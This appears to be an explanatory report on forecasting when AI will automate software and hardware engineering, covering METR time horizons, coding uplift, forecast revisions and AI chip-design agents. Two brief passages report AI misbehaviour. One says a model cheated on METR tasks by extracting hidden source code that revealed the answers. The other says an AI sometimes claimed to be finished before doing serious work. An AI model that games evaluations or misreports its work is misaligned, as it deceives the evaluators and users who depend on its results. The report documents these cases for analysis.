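In March, METR (2026) noted that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models mastered its task suite. Fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon depended so heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts that a single figure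 would have meant little.

Naam's figures are a larger problem because they concern real work. Starting from 16 minutes in November 2026, the horizon must double 12.9 times to reach a working year. It would get there in autumn 2030 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in May 2034 if it doubled every seven. Both dates assume that horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on METR's tests, which is doubtful if training favours tasks that a program can check.

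### The uplift method

A coding uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference to programmers' speed, so forecasters measure AI's contribution as uplift minus one and extrapolate that. If uplift goes from 1.1x to 1.2x, programmers become only 9% faster, but AI's contribution doubles.

The AI Futures Project gives this method the most weight. The simple version of the method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially until uplift reaches 20x, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the level at which the Automated Coder arrives. If uplift is u today and (uplift − 1) doubles every d months, the wait is d × log₂(19 ÷ (u − 1)) months. The table starts in August 2026.

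| Uplift today | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Doublings to 20x | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | Mid-2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 7 months | 6.6 | Mid-2030 |

The middle row gives Kokotajlo's own estimates. The top row assumes that what Anthropic's staff say is accurate, and the bottom row reflects the view of a sceptic who trusts only controlled trials and expects slower growth.

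The choice of target affects the date less here than in the time-horizon method. The AI Futures Project's full model puts the Automated Coder at about 32x in the median case, and using that target with the middle row's other inputs delays the date by three and a half months. Kokotajlo uses the lower figure because AIs may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people do. In the full model, the doubling time also shortens as AI takes over more kinds of coding and speeds up AI research, which helps explain why his published median is earlier than May 2028.

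This method has a clearer target than the time horizon does, but the current level is far harder to measure. The estimates in the table range from 1.2x to 4x, so the AI's contribution above the 1x baseline is fifteen times larger at the high end than at the low end.

### How anyone knows what the uplift is

METR ran a randomized trial in 2025 to measure uplift. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used early-2025 tools, so its result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still the best evidence that programmers are poor judges of their own speed.

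METR repeated the trial and listed the follow-up in its February progress report (METR, 2026). This time AI sped programmers up by between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought this estimate was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it. The effect can be large. If half the programmers in a firm get a 1.1x speedup from AI, the other half get 3x, and everyone in the second half refuses to take part, the trial would measure 1.1x while the firm as a whole gets 1.6x. As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so randomized trials of this kind may soon stop working.

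Staff surveys avoid that difficulty but bring back the one from 2025. Anthropic's employees estimated their coding uplift at 1.25x in one survey and 4x in another seven months later. The AI's contribution above the 1x baseline therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings of two months each. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because one of the models in use, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo uses a more cautious five months.

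METR (2026) criticized a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from programmers.

A biased survey can still give a usable doubling time. If employees always report three times the AI's actual contribution, their 4x is really 2x, but the contribution still doubles every 3.5 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in November 2027 instead of mid-2027. If the bias is growing, however, the survey will make the doubling time look too short. This may happen when a company's staff become more enthusiastic about its product.

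METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far, because METR could look inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main findings. AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

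Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying publishing it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The figure measures the speed of progress in AI capabilities rather than coding uplift. That progress depends on computing power and good ideas as well as on code, so programmers could be four times as fast while the company's research only doubles its pace. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed this problem using Anthropic's reported output of code, though others at METR disagree with his conclusions. He starts from Amdahl's law. If other work used to fill half of engineers' time, and every piece of code needs its share of that work, speeding up coding alone can at most double their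 output of code. A company that produces far more than twice as much code must therefore have sped up the other work too, or be producing code of less value.

Combining METR's two November results by halving the 3.6-month doubling time, because progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, would count some of the acceleration twice. The newest models on METR's chart already come from the faster period. Cotra considers what happens if the acceleration keeps compounding. Her extrapolation, which she calls naive, gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

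### The revenue method

The AI Futures Project gives some weight to a third method, which uses the leading AI company's revenue as a sign of how useful AI has become. The method relates that revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses the company's revenue when the Automated Coder arrives, then extends these trends to find when revenue will reach that level.

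Suppose the answer is 30 times today's revenue. At tenfold growth a year, that takes about 18 months. At fivefold growth, the low end of what the group now expects, it takes 25. Companies count revenue carefully, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sells instead of using for research, and there's no good way to check the guess of 30. The agreement between the three methods kept Kokotajlo close to his model's output, but it is only mildly reassuring because he had chosen the inputs to all of them.

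### Work that is hard to check

All of these trends rely on work whose success someone can measure quickly, which may be the part of engineering that AI takes over first. Greenblatt gives two reasons why such work is easier for AI. Companies can train on it directly, because a program can grade millions of attempts. The AI can also check its own work on the job by writing tests, trying a solution, seeing what fails and trying again, so a bad decision wastes an hour instead of ruining the project. Greenblatt thinks the second reason matters more, because tasks that an AI can check for itself are much easier for it than tasks that only the company can check.

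He tested this in the spring on software projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. The code was poor, and the AI sometimes said it was finished before attempting any serious improvement, but repeated testing made up for much of that. He then asked it to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimized, and it made progress worth between a few days and a little over a week of work. It was bad at finding ideas and choosing between them, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments.

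Newer models have also fallen short on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models that attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A software engineer's job lies between Greenblatt's two experiments. Rewriting a payroll system so that it gives the same results as the old one is easy to check. The decision to replace the system at all is hard to check, and it may take years to learn whether it was right. An engineer who mostly does the first kind of work should give more weight to the dates in the tables above than one who mostly does the second.

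Dating the second kind is much harder. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check work will remain difficult to establish, and the move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar gives no doubling time. Greenblatt's views allow a rough estimate. He thinks that where companies can't train heavily on a task, an AI's judgement comes mostly from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He also thinks pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, the 3.6-month doubling time becomes 7 to 11 months for work that depends on judgement, and the 9.4 doublings from 3 hours to a working year would be complete between late 2031 and autumn 2034. These dates are probably too early, because AIs start from a lower level on this kind of work, though Greenblatt also thought that a large increase in computing power might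 speed up pretraining in 2026.

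## How forecasts have been revised, and how far new evidence should move them

The inputs to these calculations change every few months, and the forecast dates change with them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's revisions are unusually well documented, because the AI Futures Project published their full history after newspapers misreported one of them. Most of that history concerns general AI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, so the medians for the two need separate tables.

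### General AI medians since 2018

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kokotajlo | about 2070 | First recorded figure |
| Early 2020 | Kokotajlo | about 2050 | None |
| November 2020 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | None |
| 2021 | Lifland | 2060 | First recorded figure |
| August 2021 | Kokotajlo | 2029 | None |
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2050 | AI beat his expectations on two tests, MATH and MMLU |
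| December 2022 | Kokotajlo | 2027 | None; he had just joined OpenAI |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2038 | Forgotten; probably faster progress than he expected |
| Mid-2024 | Lifland | 2035 | Forgotten; partly the company he kept |
| December 2024 | Lifland | 2032 | Early versions of the group's model; a high score on a research test |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
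| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | Results from the group's model |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to the model; signs that AI slowed programmers |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | None |
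| January 2026 | Lifland | January 2035 | The new model, plus his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | Both | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |
| November 2026 | Whole group | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The oldest entries are rough. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's 2070 median from the 30% chance by 2040 that Kokotajlo had entered on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The 2030 figure from November 2020 was for a different event, a "point of no return".

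Some of these revisions should influence an outsider much more than others. Kokotajlo's move in August 2025 followed a talk with Greenblatt, so anyone who had already read Greenblatt learned little from it. Lifland has adjusted his forecast twice for reasons unrelated to anything an AI did. He thinks he moved from 2038 to 2035 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AI sooner. In 2021 he had leaned toward later dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety tend to be those who expect AI early.

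In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, Greenblatt placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then changed his mind after checking his own numbers and finding that he was close to Lifland. He attributed the change mostly to thinking more carefully.

The model correction of July 2025 is more instructive. Three months earlier, two versions of the group's model had given medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected that the model contained mistakes or omissions. The group then quietly updated the model, moving the medians to 2029 and 2030. An outside critic who had seen the update pointed out mistakes in the work, and the group paid him $500 and promised to fix most of them. Lifland had allowed for errors he couldn't identify, and in August 2026 he judged that his 2030 median looked more accurate than the model's earlier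 date.

Greenblatt explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) why he had lengthened his timeline even though progress hadn't slowed. By his measure, METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But he had thought it plausible that AI would reach 8-hour tasks by August 2025, and it had not, so he became more doubtful about full automation of AI research before 2028. He also saw a reasonable case that the same data raised the chance of full automation by 2033, since the fast trend now looked more dependable, but he didn't think this outweighed the disappointment. News about AI should move a forecast only by as much as it differs from what the forecaster expected.

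### Automated Coder medians in 2026

The Automated Coder record is shorter and has moved in one direction.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Someone planning around Kokotajlo's date had nearly four years left in January and fifteen months left in August. Lifland's date also moved by about two years, so the gap between their dates barely changed. Both men were responding to the same evidence, but they still disagreed about how far to trust the model.

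In April the AI Futures Project gave several reasons for revising its forecast. It had switched to METR's revised task suite and added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

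That last change, from three years to one, removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which is six months at his new pace. On a simple extrapolation, roughly a third of his move came from a new opinion about how good the AI has to be, and most of the rest from new estimates of how fast it is improving. A reader who trusts METR's data but not Kokotajlo's impressions could accept the new pace and keep the three-year target.

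The forecast moved less in August, when the group also added the uplift and revenue methods. In November the group instead published a new date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### An old mode against a new median

Around the turn of the year, several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their date later. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared its old modal year, 2027, with the output of its new model. That output was based on Lifland's median inputs, which the website used by default, but readers took it for Kokotajlo's opinion.

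The mistake persisted into October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. His median for general AI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 the following January, so it moved by about two and a half years, not seven. The report was also out of date by October, because he had moved his median to an earlier date in April.

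The forecasters share some of the blame, since they admit that they didn't prominently report their old medians or their new mode. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they started writing but had moved later by the time they published, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. A reported revision is worth acting on only if the old and new forecasts come from the same person and give the same statistic for the same event.

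### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo had a good record before *AI 2027*. In 2021 he wrote an essay imagining the years up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes the essay as "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each of the scenario's numerical predictions a pace, where 1x means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5x means that it moved half as fast. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, six months after the scenario was published, while the scenario's prediction was two months. Its annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software bugs, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted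 85%.

Averaged by category, progress ran at 58–66% of the scenario's pace, which the authors rounded to 65%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they think this is a worse measure. A drawing error made a large difference to one item. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace the forecasters had intended, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the incorrect graph they published.

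In July 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. Part of the rise may have come from dropping the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 from the August version, since SWE-bench had been one of the slow ones.

A pace converts easily into a date. The scenario has AI taking over coding from about January 2027, 21 months after publication, so the real wait is 21 months divided by the pace:

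| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Months from April 2025 | Coding automation begins |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |

These dates assume the pace holds. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their 65% date from late 2027 to mid-2028 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on.

The average also hides a large swing. In February, AI's speed-up of research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues worked out from METR's report that a closely related measure was five months ahead of it. That is a large change for nine months, and I expect poor measurement explains much of it.

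### Other people's forecasts

Short-range forecasts by many people give a broader test. Epoch AI, working with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
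|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
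| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents predicted test scores well but real-world outcomes badly. They guessed revenue at half its actual level and public concern at three times its actual level. The revenue error came partly from an outdated starting figure in the question, but many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in the year, and it grew about 4.8-fold.

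People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on one-year forecasts as people who expected them later. A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores very well and still be wrong about what high scores will lead to, so a good one-year record is only weak evidence for either a two-year or a ten-year timeline.

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. In her next forecast, on 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The leading model's time horizon was then about five hours, and slightly less than two doublings a year would have taken it to just under 20. She added a little in case the faster recent pace was the true trend. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, seven weeks after making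 the forecast, Cotra (2026) withdrew it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

She gave up on her 24-hour forecast before any model had been measured at that length. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and she no longer believed that AI would still fail half of 24-hour tasks ten months later. Her correction may have gone too far. METR's November results put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, the top of her January range and well short of 100, although METR had changed its tasks by then and newer models have come out since. Greenblatt's expectations also proved too low. In the autumn of 2025 he read METR's trend as giving 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026, and AI reached both in April.

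In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts from a wider group with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, and Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI careers and forecasting, reckons it would have been sensible to read their "six months" as "six to 18 months".

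Todd also graded his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He had predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but AI scored 53% a year before the forecast date. Three of his formal forecasts landed inside his stated ranges, and the two that missed both predicted far too little progress. He attributes the misses to setting his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and to treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as tiny, when on a steady trend it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

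The forecasters who expected slow change were right about jobs. Todd, like most of the people he scored, had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. His "six to 18 months" rule of thumb also comes from a period of rapid progress, and he could apply it only to predictions whose dates had passed.

### Dario Amodei's dated predictions

Amodei runs Anthropic, and he has made three predictions that a reader can check.

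In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest, and might be writing essentially all of it by March 2026. If he meant code in general, he was wrong. The JetBrains survey found AI writing about 47% of new code in 2026. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in autumn 2025, concluded that the 90% prediction had not come true when it fell due, though he found the details complicated. If Amodei meant companies like his own, he was closer. Claude probably wrote a majority of Anthropic's committed code by that autumn, and it wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. Todd's correction would stretch six months to eighteen, moving the deadline to September 2026. Anthropic may well have passed 90% by then, which would make Amodei right about his own company but up to a year late.

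The prediction was also less significant than it sounded. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20–40% when AI was already writing much of their code.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. The twelve months end next month, and on a strict reading the prediction is failing, because in September Anthropic rated none of its own research and development work as fully autonomous. Amodei did say "might" and "most", and Claude writes most of the company's code, but writing code is only part of the job, and "from start to finish" seems to mean the whole job. If Todd's factor of three also applies here, twelve months becomes thirty-six, and the outer date is January 2029.

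The largest claim is Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Greenblatt gave it a 6% chance and proposed counting it as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI plainly can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. He also compressed the *AI 2027* timeline to work out what should happen along the way if the forecast were right. On that timeline, Anthropic's research engineers would work almost three times as fast with AI by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and AI would do virtually all research engineering by December.

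Estimates differ on whether Anthropic is on that schedule. Its staff's April estimate of 4x is ahead of it, while Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2x is behind. On the public evidence, the December checkpoint looks like a miss. But Greenblatt based his 6% mainly on the METR trend, which AI then outpaced. The AI Futures forecasters now put the chance of something about as strong before 2028 at 35–65%, so if Amodei is wrong, he may be off by one year rather than ten.

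### When a revision is a warning sign

Forecasters should change their minds in response to new evidence, but they shouldn't be able to predict which way. If someone expects to think AI by 2030 is more likely next year than they do now, they already have a reason to raise their probability today. Their current probability for a fixed date should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

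For example, in August Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, including a 10% chance of arriving before January 2027. His probability would rise to 100% if it arrives before that January and fall to 44.4% if it doesn't. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 44.4, or 50%, the same as his August forecast.

Median dates don't follow the same rule. If there is no Automated Coder by January, Halstead's median moves from the end of 2028 to the middle of 2029, although he has made no mistake. A forecaster whose median moves a few months later each year may therefore be honest. Kokotajlo's median for general AI moved about three and a half years later during 2025, far more than this effect can explain.

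His revisions also come in runs. His median for general AI moved earlier four times by 2022, later four times in 2025 and January 2026, and earlier three times since, counting a slight move in August. If each of these eleven moves were equally likely to go either way, there would be two or fewer changes of direction only about 5% of the time. The test is rough, because he sometimes announced one change of view in several steps and because medians drift. It still suggests that he tends to move too little at first and then keep going, so after one large move, a reader might reasonably expect another in the same direction.

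Large revisions suggest a different fault, that the original range was too narrow. In August even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated from METR's report that it was. One such miss proves little, since a 4% event should happen once in 25 forecasts, but Cotra's January range and two of Todd's forecasts missed in the same direction. The group looked for the flaw in its model and reached no firm conclusion. Until someone finds it, anyone using these forecasts should widen them at both ends, because a model that was too slow in August could be too fast now.

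According to the AI Futures Project, another year of evidence should on average reduce the uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive, but could easily increase it. If AI progress disappoints, the probability spreads out over many later years.

### Working out an update

A reader can do a simple version of this. Suppose AI will be able to do a software engineer's work in either about two years or about ten. The reader starts with even odds. For each piece of news, they estimate how likely it would be in each case and multiply the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The likelihoods here are assumptions.

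| News | Chance of seeing it if two years | Chance of seeing it if ten years | Odds afterwards | Chance of two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Time horizons double quickly | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Developer employment stays stable | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |

Fast doubling is twice as likely in the two-year case as in the ten-year case, so seeing it doubles the odds of the two-year case. Stable employment lowers those odds only slightly, because firms may take years to cut jobs after AI becomes capable, and employment could easily hold steady for now in either case. The final odds are the same whichever evidence arrives first.

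If fast doubling has likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4 in the same table, slow doubling has likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.6, and it would have cut the chance of two years from 50% to 25%. Someone who would not have lowered their estimate after slow doubling is not justified in raising it to 67% after fast doubling. Tadepalli makes a similar complaint, calling people's reactions to METR's November report "suspiciously asymmetric".

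The other common mistake is to count one fact several times. Fast-growing time horizons, rising benchmark scores and enthusiastic responses to staff surveys can all come from the same few models. Three independent signs, each twice as likely in the two-year case, would move even odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. If they are one sign reported three times, the probability is only 67%.

METR's report on Anthropic is the hardest recent case. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats it as strong evidence for earlier dates because AI was already speeding up research more, and improving faster, than he had realized. Tadepalli thinks people have read too much into it. Some outside analyses, including his own first one, leaned on informal polls in which Anthropic's staff put their speed-up as high as 12x. He calculates that even 7x would imply that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers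 than give up its best models, which he doubts its researchers would accept. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that into a speed-up of about 1.3x, far below 12x, though the full benefit must be larger because the comparison is with an older AI rather than with none.

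In the same calculation, a reader who sides with Davidson might treat the report as three times as likely in the two-year case, which raises the probability from 57% to 80%. A reader persuaded by Tadepalli might treat it as one and a half times as likely and end at 67%. Mowshowitz gives some people a reason to move less than either. He thinks many of November's dramatic revisions were late corrections by people who hadn't believed Anthropic and OpenAI, which had been describing this acceleration for months. Anyone who had already believed the companies should count only what METR added, which was mainly confirmation from outsiders who had been given access.

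## Forecasts for chip design and other hardware engineering

Nearly all the evidence so far is about software rather than the design of chips, circuit boards, machines and vehicles. But some hardware engineers do work so similar to programming that the software forecasts partly apply to them.

### How a chip gets made

Engineers describe a digital chip in code, usually register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuit computes and stores on each tick of its clock. Most of the other steps in chip design also happen on a computer.

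| Step | What engineers do | Like software? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Decide what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power | Like deciding what program to build |
| Hardware description | Write the RTL code | Yes |
| Verification | Simulate the code and compare it with a trusted reference | Yes, but stricter and slower |
| Physical layout | Use software to turn the code into gates, place them and wire them together | Yes, though the tools can take hours |
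| Manufacture | Send the layout to a factory ("tape-out") and wait for chips | No, waits on a factory |
| Test | Power up the first chips and look for faults | Mostly no, waits on a laboratory |

A new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper from Verkor, which builds chip-design agents. Verification often accounts for more than half of the spending, because a manufactured chip can't be patched like software. Fixing a bug requires new masks, the stencils that print the circuit, and a set for the newest manufacturing process costs over $30 million.

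### What AI agents have built

*Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, a 2023 paper, describes a processor that AI generated in under five hours, compared with about 5,000 hours for engineers to design an equivalent one. It ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel 486, a chip common in the early 1990s.

The 2026 agents work more like engineers. Verkor's agent turned a 219-word requirements document into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours, writing the code, testing it and revising the design when the layout ran too slowly. The processor's benchmark score roughly matches that of a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. Nobody has manufactured it, and the layout uses a research design kit that doesn't match any real factory's process. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, published in May, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an accelerator for language models that a newer version of the agent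 designed in 80 hours. They write that the system now handles tasks 80 times larger, though designing the accelerator took only 12 times as much computing, measured by cost, as designing the first processor.

Other teams have covered the later steps. In *ChipOmni* (2026), Wang, Mao and colleagues turned a plain-English processor specification into a small system-on-chip whose layout passed the final physical checks before manufacture. In *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), an agent met the timing targets and cleared the rule violations on three industrial designs for a 28-nanometre process, an older technology that factories still use.

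These are single successes, so they don't show how often agents fail. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this over 9,136 attempts by four agents running models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The main task was to write RTL code for circuits that run a small language model, and each design had to match a reference exactly on tests the agent had never seen. Depending on the agent, 48–61% of attempts succeeded. When agents had to build a full-size design without a working one to adapt, the success rate was 26–40%. About a quarter of all attempts ran out of time or budget, so success rates would probably rise with higher limits.

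The researchers also ran new test sequences on 69 accepted designs, and 45 of the designs failed at least one, although 96% of the individual sequences passed. A team building a web application could tolerate that and fix the faults as users reported them, but any one of those faults in a manufactured chip might require new masks.

Agents succeeded in 38% of attempts when the tests reported only wrong outputs, and in 77% when the tests also showed the first stored value that had gone wrong. People have to supply the reference for such tests, at least for now, and agents are still weak at writing the tests themselves. In the ChipOmni experiments, the system's checks for 83 real designs caught 18% of deliberately planted faults, up from 10% for the underlying model alone. *AgentDV* (2026) describes verification as still highly manual and warns that a wrong reference can let a faulty design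 pass.

Hardware agents probably lag behind software agents because they have trained on fewer hardware designs. *DUET* (2025) attributes the gap partly to models' poor grasp of RTL code. Krishna and colleagues saw their agent wrongly reason, as if it were writing software, that fewer lines of dependent code would make a circuit faster. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) reports better designs when agents write something closer to ordinary software and existing tools convert it to RTL. Chip companies keep most real designs private, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese investors' newsletter. It also describes start-ups that sell chip-design training tasks to AI companies, so the shortage of training material may not last.

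### How much people still do

Two more projects reached working hardware. At the start-up Architect Labs, two people wrote the specification for an accelerator called Redwood, and the company reported that its AI did the rest in under two weeks. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls Redwood "a prototype and a projection". In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended a simple processor under a person's direction. Both projects ran on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, so mistakes are cheap to fix and there is no wait for a factory.

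OpenAI's Jalapeño chip differs in that it has been manufactured. OpenAI says the work from initial design to tape-out took nine months and that its own models sped up parts of it. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the newsletter SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from when the team was hired. Tom's Hardware notes that it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI.

| Project | AI's share | People's share | Furthest stage |
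|---|---|---|---|
| Verkor's processor | Design, code, tests, layout | 219-word document; decided when to stop | Layout |
| Verkor's accelerator | Architecture, code, tests, layout | Instructions, research papers, review | Simulation and FPGA layout |
| ChipOmni's system-on-chip | Everything after the specification | Specification | Layout that passed final checks |
| Redwood | Code, verification, firmware | Two architects wrote the specification | Running on an FPGA |
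| Extended processor | Code, detailed design, verification | Goals, ideas, approval, when to stop | Running on an FPGA |
| Jalapeño | Parts of design and optimization | The rest | Manufactured chip |

The AI's share is smallest in Jalapeño, the one project that went to a factory. That may be partly because the team designed it with older models, but one would also expect it when mistakes cost tens of millions of dollars. Krishna and colleagues call human review the major bottleneck even for their own designs.

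### The dispute over Google's layout method

The longest-running argument about AI in chip design is about macro placement, which means deciding where to put a chip's large blocks, mostly memory. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a method, later named AlphaChip, that learned to do this by reinforcement learning. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that took human experts months.

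Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often did better. Igor Markov of Synopsys, which sells chip-design tools, argued that the Google paper left out data needed to check its results and compared the method with weak alternatives. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had skipped the method's pre-training, used far less computing power and stopped training too early. They added that Google had used AlphaChip layouts in three generations of its own AI chips. *Nature* reviewed the paper and let it stand with an addendum.

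Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work. It doesn't settle the critics' question of whether they are better than what a good commercial tool would have produced, and outsiders can't run that comparison on Google's private designs. Five years after the paper, *PDAGENT-BENCH* still describes macro placement as a problem that "lacks effective algorithms". The dispute gives forecasters a reason to discount a company's report about its own chips until someone outside has repeated the result.

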